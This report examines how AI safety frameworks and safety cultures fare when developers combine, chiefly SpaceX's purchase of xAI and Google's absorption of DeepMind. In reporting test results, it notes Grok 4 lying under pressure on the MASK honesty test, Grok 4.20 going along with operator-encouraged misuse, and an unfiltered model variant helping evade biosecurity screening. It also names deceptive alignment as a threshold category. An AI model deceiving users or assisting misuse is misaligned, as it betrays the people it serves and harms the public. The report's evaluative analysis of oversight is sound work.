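# What happens to safety frameworks and safety cultures when AI developers combine

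## What two AI developers have to reconcile

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on how they will keep those models from causing severe harm. These documents differ in which dangers they cover, how they measure those dangers and who makes the final decision. When two developers combine, through a purchase, a merger or some looser arrangement, someone has to decide which document applies, whose tests a new model must pass and which staff can hold up a release. The two staffs also have to settle, often without discussing it, whose habits to follow in situations the documents don't cover.

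In a safety framework, an AI developer publishes which severe risks it tests for, which results require action, and what action follows. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. Twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models.

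### What a safety framework contains

METR identifies nine elements that recur across the twelve documents. The central one is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards or a halt. Two elements are security for the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can get a released model to do. Two more are the conditions for halting release and the conditions for halting development. Another two concern how often the developer tests a model and whether it tries to draw out everything the model can do. The last two are accountability and a procedure for revising the document.

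All twelve companies include protections at release, some form of accountability and a revision procedure. Only nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability.

In a deal, the procedure for revising a safety framework may matter more than anything else in it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees. Whoever controls the board can therefore rewrite the policy. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, so another revision under a new owner would not be unusual.

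Astra, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, shows how a threshold works in practice. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. On August 7, 2026, before releasing Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model. By September 1 it had confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A Critical rating calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore put all Astra work under its strictest security rules, and many experiments stopped until engineers had moved them to safer systems, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

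A threshold is only as good as the tests that detect when a model crosses it. An evaluation regime is the whole set of tests a developer runs on its models, with their timing, methods, pass marks and testers. OpenAI's regime includes outside testing by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), which covers a later model, lists access on October 26, first findings on October 30, revised versions of the model on November 6, a final report on November 13 and public release on November 17. The testers worked with several variants, including one without its biological safeguards. They found that an early variant, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

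A red line is something a developer says it will not do or allow, whatever the commercial cost. Someone has to decide whether a particular use crosses it, and a deal between developers can change who decides. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies with the help of an outside panel, also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use broke no red line because a human kept the final decision.

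The last of these terms, disclosure practice, means what a developer publishes or reports about its models' risks, tests and incidents, and when. Most disclosure is in system cards, which are published with a model and report its safety tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the day of the model's release and has chapters on training, internal use, capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally. Two companies with equally candid staff could still publish quite different information about their models.

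### Five frameworks compared

The table covers the five American developers most often compared. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rework the document, but in November it still rated GPT-6.2 in the existing categories. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (which makes the Grok models) combine METR's comparison with the changes and weaknesses that the Future of Life Institute recorded up to June 2026. xAI has revised its framework since METR's comparison. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

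| Developer | Risks covered | Form of threshold | What a crossing requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Mostly verbal descriptions of an ability | The company's planned protections, plus analysis in a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust as well in some cases |
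| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two verbal levels, High and Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: during development too | Leadership, which can override an internal advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels", worked out from paths to severe harm | Added security and limits at release | Unclear who could halt a release independently of executives |
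| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological; later, loss of control | Moderate, high or critical, by how far a model advances a threat scenario | At critical, a stop to development if mitigation fails | Meta itself; the Institute urges an audit mechanism |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Numerical benchmarks | Conditions for halting release, which the Institute judges non-binding in effect | xAI itself; the Institute found no meaningful safety team |

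One obvious gap is that Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate row for cyberattack, the risk that held up so much work at OpenAI. A company that combined the two frameworks would have to decide whether a model like Astra had crossed a threshold.

All five developers worry about biological weapons, but they measure a model's contribution against different starting points. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline. The same test result could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, and matching the labels would not reveal this difference.

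The companies also differ in how firmly they have promised to act. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It argues that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unpersuaded. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and complained of a "moving goalpost".

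Even a single developer may bring more than one document to a deal. In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation, but the new framework's contents list names manipulation and loss of control among its risk tiers, and neither is a tracked category in the older one.

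### Safety culture

Safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people treat risk when no rule settles the matter. AI developers often face such cases because their safety frameworks rely heavily on judgment. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and has its Responsible Scaling Officer make judgment calls about what the policy means.

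OpenAI's monitoring rules show how applying a written rule can depend on staff habits. When its systems flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is clear, but whether an engineer follows it and stops an expensive training run probably depends on what happened to the last person who did, which no framework records.

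A developer's daily practice can also differ from its written policy. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. In the other direction, Anthropic (2026) disclosed two lapses that few outsiders could have caught. In the notes to its October 2024 revision, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. The company then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, so a sceptic might say that it admitted its lapses and then loosened the rule.

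Pauses are perhaps the clearest case. Anthropic reserves the freedom to pause whenever it thinks fit, including in circumstances its policy does not cover. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A buyer that adopted Anthropic's entire policy would gain the same freedom to pause, but adopting the policy would not make the buyer willing to use it.

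### Forms of deal

How much of this a deal disrupts depends partly on its legal form, which affects where the staff, the model weights and the framework end up.

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who owns the weights | Whose framework it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The lab, now a subsidiary, or the buyer | The lab on paper, under the buyer's control | The lab's, until the buyer replaces it |
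| Merger | The combined company | The combined company | Two at first, then usually one |
| Internal reorganisation | The same employer | The same owner | Unchanged, though different people may carry it out |
| Joint venture | The venture, or parents who lend it staff | Whoever the contract names | Either parent's, or a new one |
| License-and-hire deal | The buyer, for most of them | The lab, with a licence for the buyer | The lab keeps its own; the buyer's covers the staff's new work |

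A purchase or a merger normally brings a change of control, a transfer of the power to direct a company. One company then has the staff, the models and the safety commitments. In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses a lab's technology and hires most of its staff without buying the company. The lab still owns the model and still has its name on the safety framework, but the people who knew how to test that model work for someone else. In a joint venture where both parents contribute to a model, each can reasonably suppose that the other's safety staff are monitoring it, unless the contract assigns the job.

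Internal reorganisations belong alongside mergers and acquisitions here, even though no developer is bought. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, such a dispute can arise without any change to the published framework.

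### Four outcomes when cultures meet

The legal form does not determine what happens to a safety culture. "Acculturation in Mergers and Acquisitions", a 1988 paper by the management scholars Afsaneh Nahavandi and Ali Malekzadeh, provides a useful vocabulary for describing what happens. It borrows its scheme from psychologists who study how ethnic groups adapt to one another. On the bought firm's side, the scheme starts with how much the staff want to keep their own culture and how attractive they find the buyer's. Combining these two attitudes gives four outcomes.

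Assimilation happens when the acquired company's staff are willing to give up their own culture and like the buyer's. In integration, they join the buyer's structure but keep much of their culture, and each side adopts something from the other. In separation, they value their own culture, dislike the buyer's and stay apart. In deculturation, they no longer hold to their old culture, but they do not adopt the buyer's because it does not attract them.

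Suppose another developer has just bought a lab with a testing arrangement like the one behind SecureBio's finding about refusals, and outside testers report a similar weakness two weeks before a launch.

- Under assimilation, the lab's safety team passes the report to the buyer's reviewers, who apply the buyer's pass mark. This is an improvement if the buyer is stricter. If it is laxer, a launch that the old lab would have delayed goes ahead.
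- Under integration, the team keeps its outside testers and its own methods, but the decision belongs to a joint body. The two sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure.
- Under separation, the team applies its own framework and can hold the launch itself. That power lasts as long as the owner tolerates it, since the owner controls the budget and the computers.
- Under deculturation, the report arrives and nobody is sure whose job it is. The colleague who used to chase such things has left, and the buyer's procedure is a form that the team fills in without much conviction.

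Deculturation is the hardest of these to detect from outside, because the framework may still be on the website and the system card may still appear on time.

Nahavandi and Malekzadeh's paper is theoretical and covers company culture in general, and a safety team complicates how it applies. A safety team may have more in common with the other developer's safety team than with its own sales department, so one deal could produce integration among the safety teams and assimilation everywhere else. In their scheme, the buyer also has preferences, which depend on how far it tolerates different cultures within the company and how closely related the two businesses are. Nahavandi and Malekzadeh expected the most strain where the two firms want different outcomes. This would be the case if a lab agreed to a sale expecting separation but the buyer had always intended assimilation, and the lab's safety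 staff could respond by taking their knowledge to a competitor.

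## SpaceX's purchase of xAI

In February 2026 the rocket and satellite company SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Elon Musk had founded both companies. xAI published one safety framework shortly before the deal and another a few months after it, so the two can be compared directly. SpaceX then sold shares to the public, which required it to describe the risks of its new AI business to investors. The effect of the purchase is hard to isolate, because new AI laws, a scandal over sexualised images and a wave of resignations came within the same few months, and any of these could have changed xAI's practices on its own.

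### From X to Cursor

xAI had already been through one merger. In March 2025 it acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter. SpaceX acquired xAI in turn on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus it filed before its share sale. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) notes. SpaceX describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", since Musk controlled the companies on each side.

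Staff were leaving xAI as the deal went through. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of xAI's founding team had gone by February 11, and that two cofounders and at least six other researchers had left in the previous few weeks. Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, was one of the cofounders who left. More cofounders had left by late March, and that month Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

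SpaceX listed its shares on June 12 and raised $75 billion. In the same quarter, it agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Signal reported that the purchase closed in mid-August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, and that Cursor's team announced it would join SpaceX's AI division. The division now calls itself SpaceXAI, which is only a trading name of XAI LLC, according to xAI's model card for Grok 4.6. The original developer therefore still exists as a company.

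Technical work with Cursor began before the deal closed. When the two companies jointly introduced Grok 4.5 in early July, Cursor was still a "soon-to-be subsidiary", according to Peers in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. xAI had further trained the model on anonymised records of work done in Cursor. An acquisition can therefore affect a model weeks before the deal closes, and combining safety tests only after closing would be too late for that model.

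The AI division is a major part of SpaceX's business. In the second quarter of 2026, it brought in $2.56 billion, compared with $962 million for the rocket business, but it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

### The framework before and after

xAI's earlier framework is dated December 30, 2025, about five weeks before the purchase. Its replacement took effect on June 30, 2026, eighteen days after the listing.

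In the December version, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits on release. First, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with SecureBio. Second, its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, an honesty test. Testers ask a model a question neutrally to learn what it takes to be true, then ask again in a situation that rewards lying, and count how often it contradicts itself.

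The June version (xAI, 2026) gives no numerical limits and names no benchmarks. It refers to thresholds and to "risk tiers" for each type of risk, but does not state where they lie. xAI commits instead to the general rule that it will develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

| Item | December 30, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use; loss of control | CBRN weapons; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
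| Main legal reference | California's AI transparency law | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Benchmarks | Four named for misuse; MASK and a flattery test for loss of control | "Public and internal benchmarks", unnamed |
| Numerical limits | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; dishonesty below 1 in 2 | None |
| Rule for release | xAI balances several factors; benefits may outweigh a risk that one benchmark shows | Acceptable risk is a precondition |
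| Timing of tests | Reviews before release | Full assessment at least once a year; smaller ones possible after an update or serious incident |
| Outside experts | Four organisations named, among them SecureBio and RAND | Expert interviews and red-teaming, with no organisation named |
| Security | Enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing | A documented goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
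| Staff concerns | Anonymous reports, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" listed as a source of warnings; no protection clause |
| Incidents | xAI may notify law enforcement | xAI reports to authorities where the law requires it |

The June text is stronger in several ways. In December, xAI could still release a model if its benefits outweighed a risk identified by a particular benchmark, an exception the new rule doesn't include. The company also reported in December that its models were less capable at hacking than a human professional, so it relied on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests. By June it was treating cyberattack as a core risk and had listed monitoring and filters as additional defences. The June text also adds harmful manipulation as a category and sets a more demanding security goal.

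The December text was easier to check. An outsider could see whether a published MASK score fell below one half, but cannot test a company's own finding that a risk is acceptable. The December text also listed the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok must withhold help, from planning an attack to getting round controls on laboratory supplies. The June version keeps the idea of blocking critical steps but does not list them. There may be a good security reason for leaving the list out, but outside testers now have less to test against.

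The old limits were not strict. Grok 4, released in July 2025, lied under pressure in 43% of cases on the MASK benchmark, a rate that would have met the limit. xAI (2025) had set the same two limits in August 2025 and promised to add others, but four months later it had added none and repeated the promise. Still, these limits were the only two statements in the framework that a published test result could directly contradict, and nothing in the new version replaces them.

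### Testing and disclosure under SpaceX

The purchase did not immediately change xAI's testing. In April 2026, two months after the deal, the company still assessed Grok 4.20 under the old framework and named the benchmarks it used. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.27 on a modified version of MASK, lower than Grok 4's rate and well below the limit. For restricted biology and chemistry, where the limit was 1 in 20, the company gave no figure and wrote only that its filter refused "almost all" direct requests.

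The same card reports that Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in 32 percent of simulated tasks where the operator's instructions encouraged it, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI said this was because the model had become better at following instructions. The company also gave outside testers an early version to probe its refusals and look for deception. In April, then, SpaceX had not stopped xAI from publishing unfavorable results or allowing outside testing.

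xAI had introduced the April card as an assessment of Grok 4.20's safety, but the stated primary purpose of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is "to detail the capabilities" of the model and show where it is most useful. The new card covers coding, engineering and office work before safety. Its safety chapters are broader than the April card's, with new sections on child safety and self-harm. They also cover refusals, attempts to get round safeguards, and a revised MASK test. Revising a test can fix faults, but it also makes scores harder to compare from one model to the next. The card is dated July 14, some days after the model's launch.

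The June framework lacks the numbers a reader would need to tell whether Grok 4.5's score of about 80 percent on a hacking test puts it in a higher risk tier, or what xAI would have to do if it did. In April, xAI had argued that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cyber risk because it did not exceed the best models then available. Grok 4.5 came much closer to the best models. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws and build working exploits, it scored 80.4 percent with its safeguards off, against 83.8 percent for the leader, Anthropic's Mythos 5. xAI adds that the released version refuses most clearly harmful cyber requests and that the ability is most useful to defenders, and both points may be right.

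Automated AI research is also missing from the four risks in xAI's framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both track a model's ability to speed up AI development as a danger. xAI tests for this ability too, using 29 tasks drawn from its own engineers' work, but presents the results among Grok 4.5's strengths. If xAI combined with either company, the two would bring different uses for the same test, since one would use it to measure risk and the other to promote the model.

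xAI has had better results since then. After Grok 4.6 was released in August, the biology software firm LatchBio ran its own test of whether a model refuses disguised requests for dangerous work while still helping with ordinary research. The version of Grok 4.6 then in service did better than any other model LatchBio had tested, and much better than versions it had tried earlier. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) presents this as independent confirmation of its safeguards, which is fair within the limits of one test. The test penalises a model for turning away legitimate scientists, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

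*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that when SpaceX launched the model on September 21, it announced new safeguards and record results on LatchBio and HackerBench, a test of how models handle malicious hacking requests. HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own test, so that record deserves less weight. SpaceX also compared the model's running costs with those of its rivals using CursorBench, which was an outside benchmark until SpaceX bought its developer, Cursor. That loss of independence matters little for a cost comparison, but it would matter more if a developer bought a firm that tests models for dangerous abilities.

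xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it tests for safety from early training through release and is hiring safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute found no meaningful safety team at xAI in its latest ratings, but these came before Grok 4.6 and 4.7, so they do not reflect the improved refusals. Better refusals do not resolve the Institute's criticism, since a small group of engineers can train a model to refuse well even if they have no power to stop a launch.

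### What SpaceX told investors

Selling shares brought a separate duty to disclose. A US company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Investors can sue if the company misstates a material fact (one a reasonable investor would consider important) or misleads them by leaving one out. Once listed, the company must also report every quarter. These duties don't depend on AI law, and they applied to xAI's business only because SpaceX, which was going public, had bought it.

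SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, including explicit content and nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. It disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad into allegations that people had used its AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised content representing children. Ireland's data protection regulator had opened a large inquiry in February 2026, and the US Federal Trade Commission was asking how the company had evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. SpaceX added that it had already lost access to certain markets because of regulatory action, and that new AI laws could force it to restrict or drop its less constrained modes.

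As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, in part because of complaints about sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. In its first quarterly report, on August 4, the amount for probable losses was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The company may have paid some claims in between, so the drop does not show that the problem had shrunk. Swift (2026) lists privacy suits, patent disputes and sexualised deepfakes among the cases in the quarterly report.

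Four months after the purchase, SpaceX told investors that it was still building the management team, structure and controls that xAI needed as part of a larger company. "Many of these steps are not yet complete," it wrote. It warned that acquisitions in general can fail because of differences in corporate culture and the loss of key staff. It had also found deficiencies in its internal controls over financial reporting and could not rule out a material weakness. The law requires managers, and later an outside auditor, to report on whether these financial controls work, but that requirement does not cover the controls a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

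In May, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, asked the SEC to review SpaceX's financial disclosures and its auditor's independence. It wrote again on June 16, four days after the listing, complaining that the filing did not disclose that most of xAI's cofounders had left between February and late March, or that Musk had spoken of rebuilding the company. SOC argued that the departures should have prompted SpaceX to consider whether xAI was still worth what its accounts showed. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Government.

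SOC owns no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before, but its complaint has some merit. In the June 1 version, SpaceX lists "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition" in its AI business as problems that may arise during rapid change. An investor reading that would not learn that most of the founders had already left. Bloomberg Government's account of the letter discusses only the value of the business and does not mention the loss of the person who led safety.

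The main weakness of investor disclosure as a safety measure is that the company owes it to people who might lose money, so a danger to the public counts only to the extent that it threatens the share price. Lawsuits over images clearly count, but a dangerous result in a weapons test might not if the company expected no fine and no lost customers. Shareholders who dislike what the company discloses can also do little about it, because Musk's shares let him decide any shareholder vote, including votes on who sits on the board.

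### How much the purchase explains

Musk controlled xAI before and after SpaceX bought it, so the purchase is a weak test of how a new owner affects a safety framework.

Some of xAI's problems predate the deal. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. That autumn, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the company had broken its own safety framework. The image complaints also seem to have begun before February, since the accounts for December include money set aside for them.

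Devin Kim, now president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a senior position. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. The companies did not immediately comment, and no court has ruled on the claims. If Kim is right, Ba, the head of safety who left within days of the purchase, had been blocking safety work.

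In August 2025, a few weeks before Kim's dismissal, xAI first promised to protect staff who report concerns. It repeated the promise in December, but the framework that took effect three weeks after Kim sued for retaliation omits it. The timing does not prove a connection, and Kim's legal protection does not depend on xAI's promise because he is suing under California law. But an employee comparing this framework with the December version could reasonably conclude that reporting concerns had become riskier.

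New laws explain much of the rest. xAI wrote in December that its framework complied with California's law, and in June it took the framework's four risks and much of its vocabulary from the EU code. The broader coverage is therefore probably due more to regulators than to SpaceX. The law is a weaker explanation for the removal of the two numerical limits. xAI adopted them in August 2025, before California's governor signed the state's law, and kept them in the version it wrote to comply with that law. It could have put the same numbers in the risk tiers that the June text mentions. It may keep figures for those tiers in an internal document, in which case it has changed what it discloses rather than how it tests.

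SpaceX does not appear to have passed its safety practices on to xAI. SpaceX has long worked under an outside safety authority, the Federal Aviation Administration. After several Starship test flights, the agency required an investigation, and the rocket could not fly again until the agency had approved any necessary fixes. xAI's new framework includes no comparable outside check. The company itself judges whether a risk is acceptable, and after a serious incident it "may" carry out a review, the same word it used in December. SpaceX would be an imperfect model anyway. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at the company, which some employees attributed to a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record.

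SpaceX's share listing may have influenced xAI's safety framework more than the purchase did, though the evidence is only circumstantial. xAI replaced the framework less than three weeks after SpaceX's shares began trading, and a listed company has reason to be careful with public promises that investors could later call misleading. Lawyers could check a promise to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions against the company's own test results, but it would be much harder to prove that a risk xAI had called acceptable was unacceptable.

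## DeepMind inside Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports, and still owns it. No AI developer had a safety framework at the time. Musk controlled both sides of the xAI deal, but DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had no control over Google. They therefore tried to write safety terms into the sale that would give them a say in how Google could use their technology. The twelve years since the sale give some idea of how much say they kept.

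### The conditions of sale

The purchase is well documented, but most of what outsiders know about its conditions comes from journalists and, later, former staff. Techyes' *Googles deepmind acquisition might be about search not robots* reproduces a report from the day after the news broke, which relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site. DeepMind had reportedly insisted on a joint ethics board that would make rules for how Google could use the lab's technology. Google set up an ethics board, but its membership and work remained unknown to the public.

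The magazine 1843 later described a much stronger arrangement. According to 9to5Google's summary, a person familiar with the deal said that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the purchase, which stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The board would also have sole control of any artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), that DeepMind created. This account appears to rest on one unnamed source. It is also somewhat doubtful because DeepMind's founders later spent years asking Google for independence, which they would have had less reason to do if they already controlled any future AGI.

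The ban on military use is harder to trace. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner writes that Google bought the lab on an explicit promise that its AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. Turner worked on DeepMind's safety team for over two years before resigning in June 2026, so he did not witness the sale. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, also treats the condition as fact. The evidence of the founders' views is firmer. In 2018, all of the founders and DeepMind as an organisation signed a public pledge, separate from the terms of the sale, not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

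DeepMind's health work was an early test of the lab's repeated promise never to share data with Google, its parent company. The lab had built Streams, an app for nurses and doctors that used live patient data from British hospitals. In 2018 Google took over the health team and the app. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* concluded that DeepMind seemed to be weakening its commitment. The move does not show that Google misused any records. But the promise depended on DeepMind and Google being separate organisations, so it meant much less once the team holding the data belonged to Google.

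### The bid for independence

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. They wanted an independent legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (May 2021) reported that Google had ended the talks. By then Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI key to the company's future, and its parent, Alphabet, had invested billions of dollars in the field.

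Turner describes the plan, which Pichai refused, as a spin-out under a semi-independent board. Such a board could have turned down a customer or delayed a release even when Google objected, whereas a division of Google can only ask its parent to do so. One obvious difficulty was that Google would have given up control over the results of research it was paying for.

The episode seems to have changed Hassabis's mind about formal safeguards. By Turner's account, he now doubts that such a board would choose well under real pressure. Hassabis came to rely on mutual trust and on having a role in Google's decisions. Turner objects that a person in that role faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. Both objections are reasonable, but Hassabis's approach has the further weakness that it depends on his keeping the role.

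### The merger with Google Brain

For nine years Google had two leading AI labs, DeepMind and its own research group, Google Brain. Brain's best-known figure was Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest engineers. Google merged the two labs in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed the company. *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that Hassabis told Mallaby around that time, "This is wartime". Mallaby concludes that the reasons for a gradual release of AI no longer held once consumers had embraced ChatGPT.

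Hassabis led the merged lab, Google DeepMind, as chief executive. Dean became Google's chief scientist and later one of the leaders of Gemini, its main family of models. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) reports that Hassabis ran the new lab with "strike teams", a method he had brought to DeepMind from video game development. He moved researchers onto shared code and gave them defined goals, which implies that many had previously worked more on their own projects. This looks like what Nahavandi and Malekzadeh call assimilation, but in an unexpected direction, with Google's researchers adopting the way of working of the lab Google had bought. But a method that speeds up product development is not necessarily a safety practice, even when it comes from a lab known for caution.

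Both Google DeepMind and its parent, Google, now do safety work. Google DeepMind has its own AI safety researchers and a vice president for responsibility, Helen King. Another vice president, Laurie Richardson, oversees trust and safety for all of Google. They jointly introduced the company's account of its AI safety work in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). DeepMind's policy staff also help assess defence partnerships, but Google holds the contract with the Pentagon.

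### The Frontier Safety Framework

The merged lab published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Version 2.0, from February 2025, had two groups of capability thresholds, one for misuse by people and one for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The current version also covers manipulation.

Google has since made the framework part of its own risk management. In answers published on an OECD transparency site, Google cites version 2.0 when describing how it identifies and evaluates AI risks across the company. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) aligns the company's methods with the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Gemini models run inside products with billions of users, so a threshold that DeepMind's researchers write can affect far more people than if the lab had stayed small and independent.

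It is less certain how much the framework commits Google to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Only four companies, not including Google, received any credit for having a senior executive dedicated to risk. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification, and they point out that an outsider cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company publishes no log of its changes.

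The framework also covers what a model can do rather than who buys it, so Google could comply with it fully and still sell Gemini to an army.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled "experimental", without a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a newsletter item from that week, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and argued that it also broke promises to the US government. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published cards with their models.

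On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card, Fortune (2025) reported. Google published a six-page card on April 16, three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager".

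Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". According to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company publishes one detailed technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available, and reports separately on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Gülen (2025) notes in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that, unlike its rivals, Google waited until it considered a model past the experimental stage before publishing a report.

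The dispute is therefore largely about when a release happens. Google counted from general availability, while its critics counted from the day the public could use the model. There is a practical argument for Google's choice, because an early model keeps changing. Google replaced the March version in May and had to rename both in a later edition of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, to distinguish them. But a person who wants help with something dangerous can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, so the critics have the stronger argument. If labeling a model "experimental" postpones disclosure, a company can also set its own deadline.

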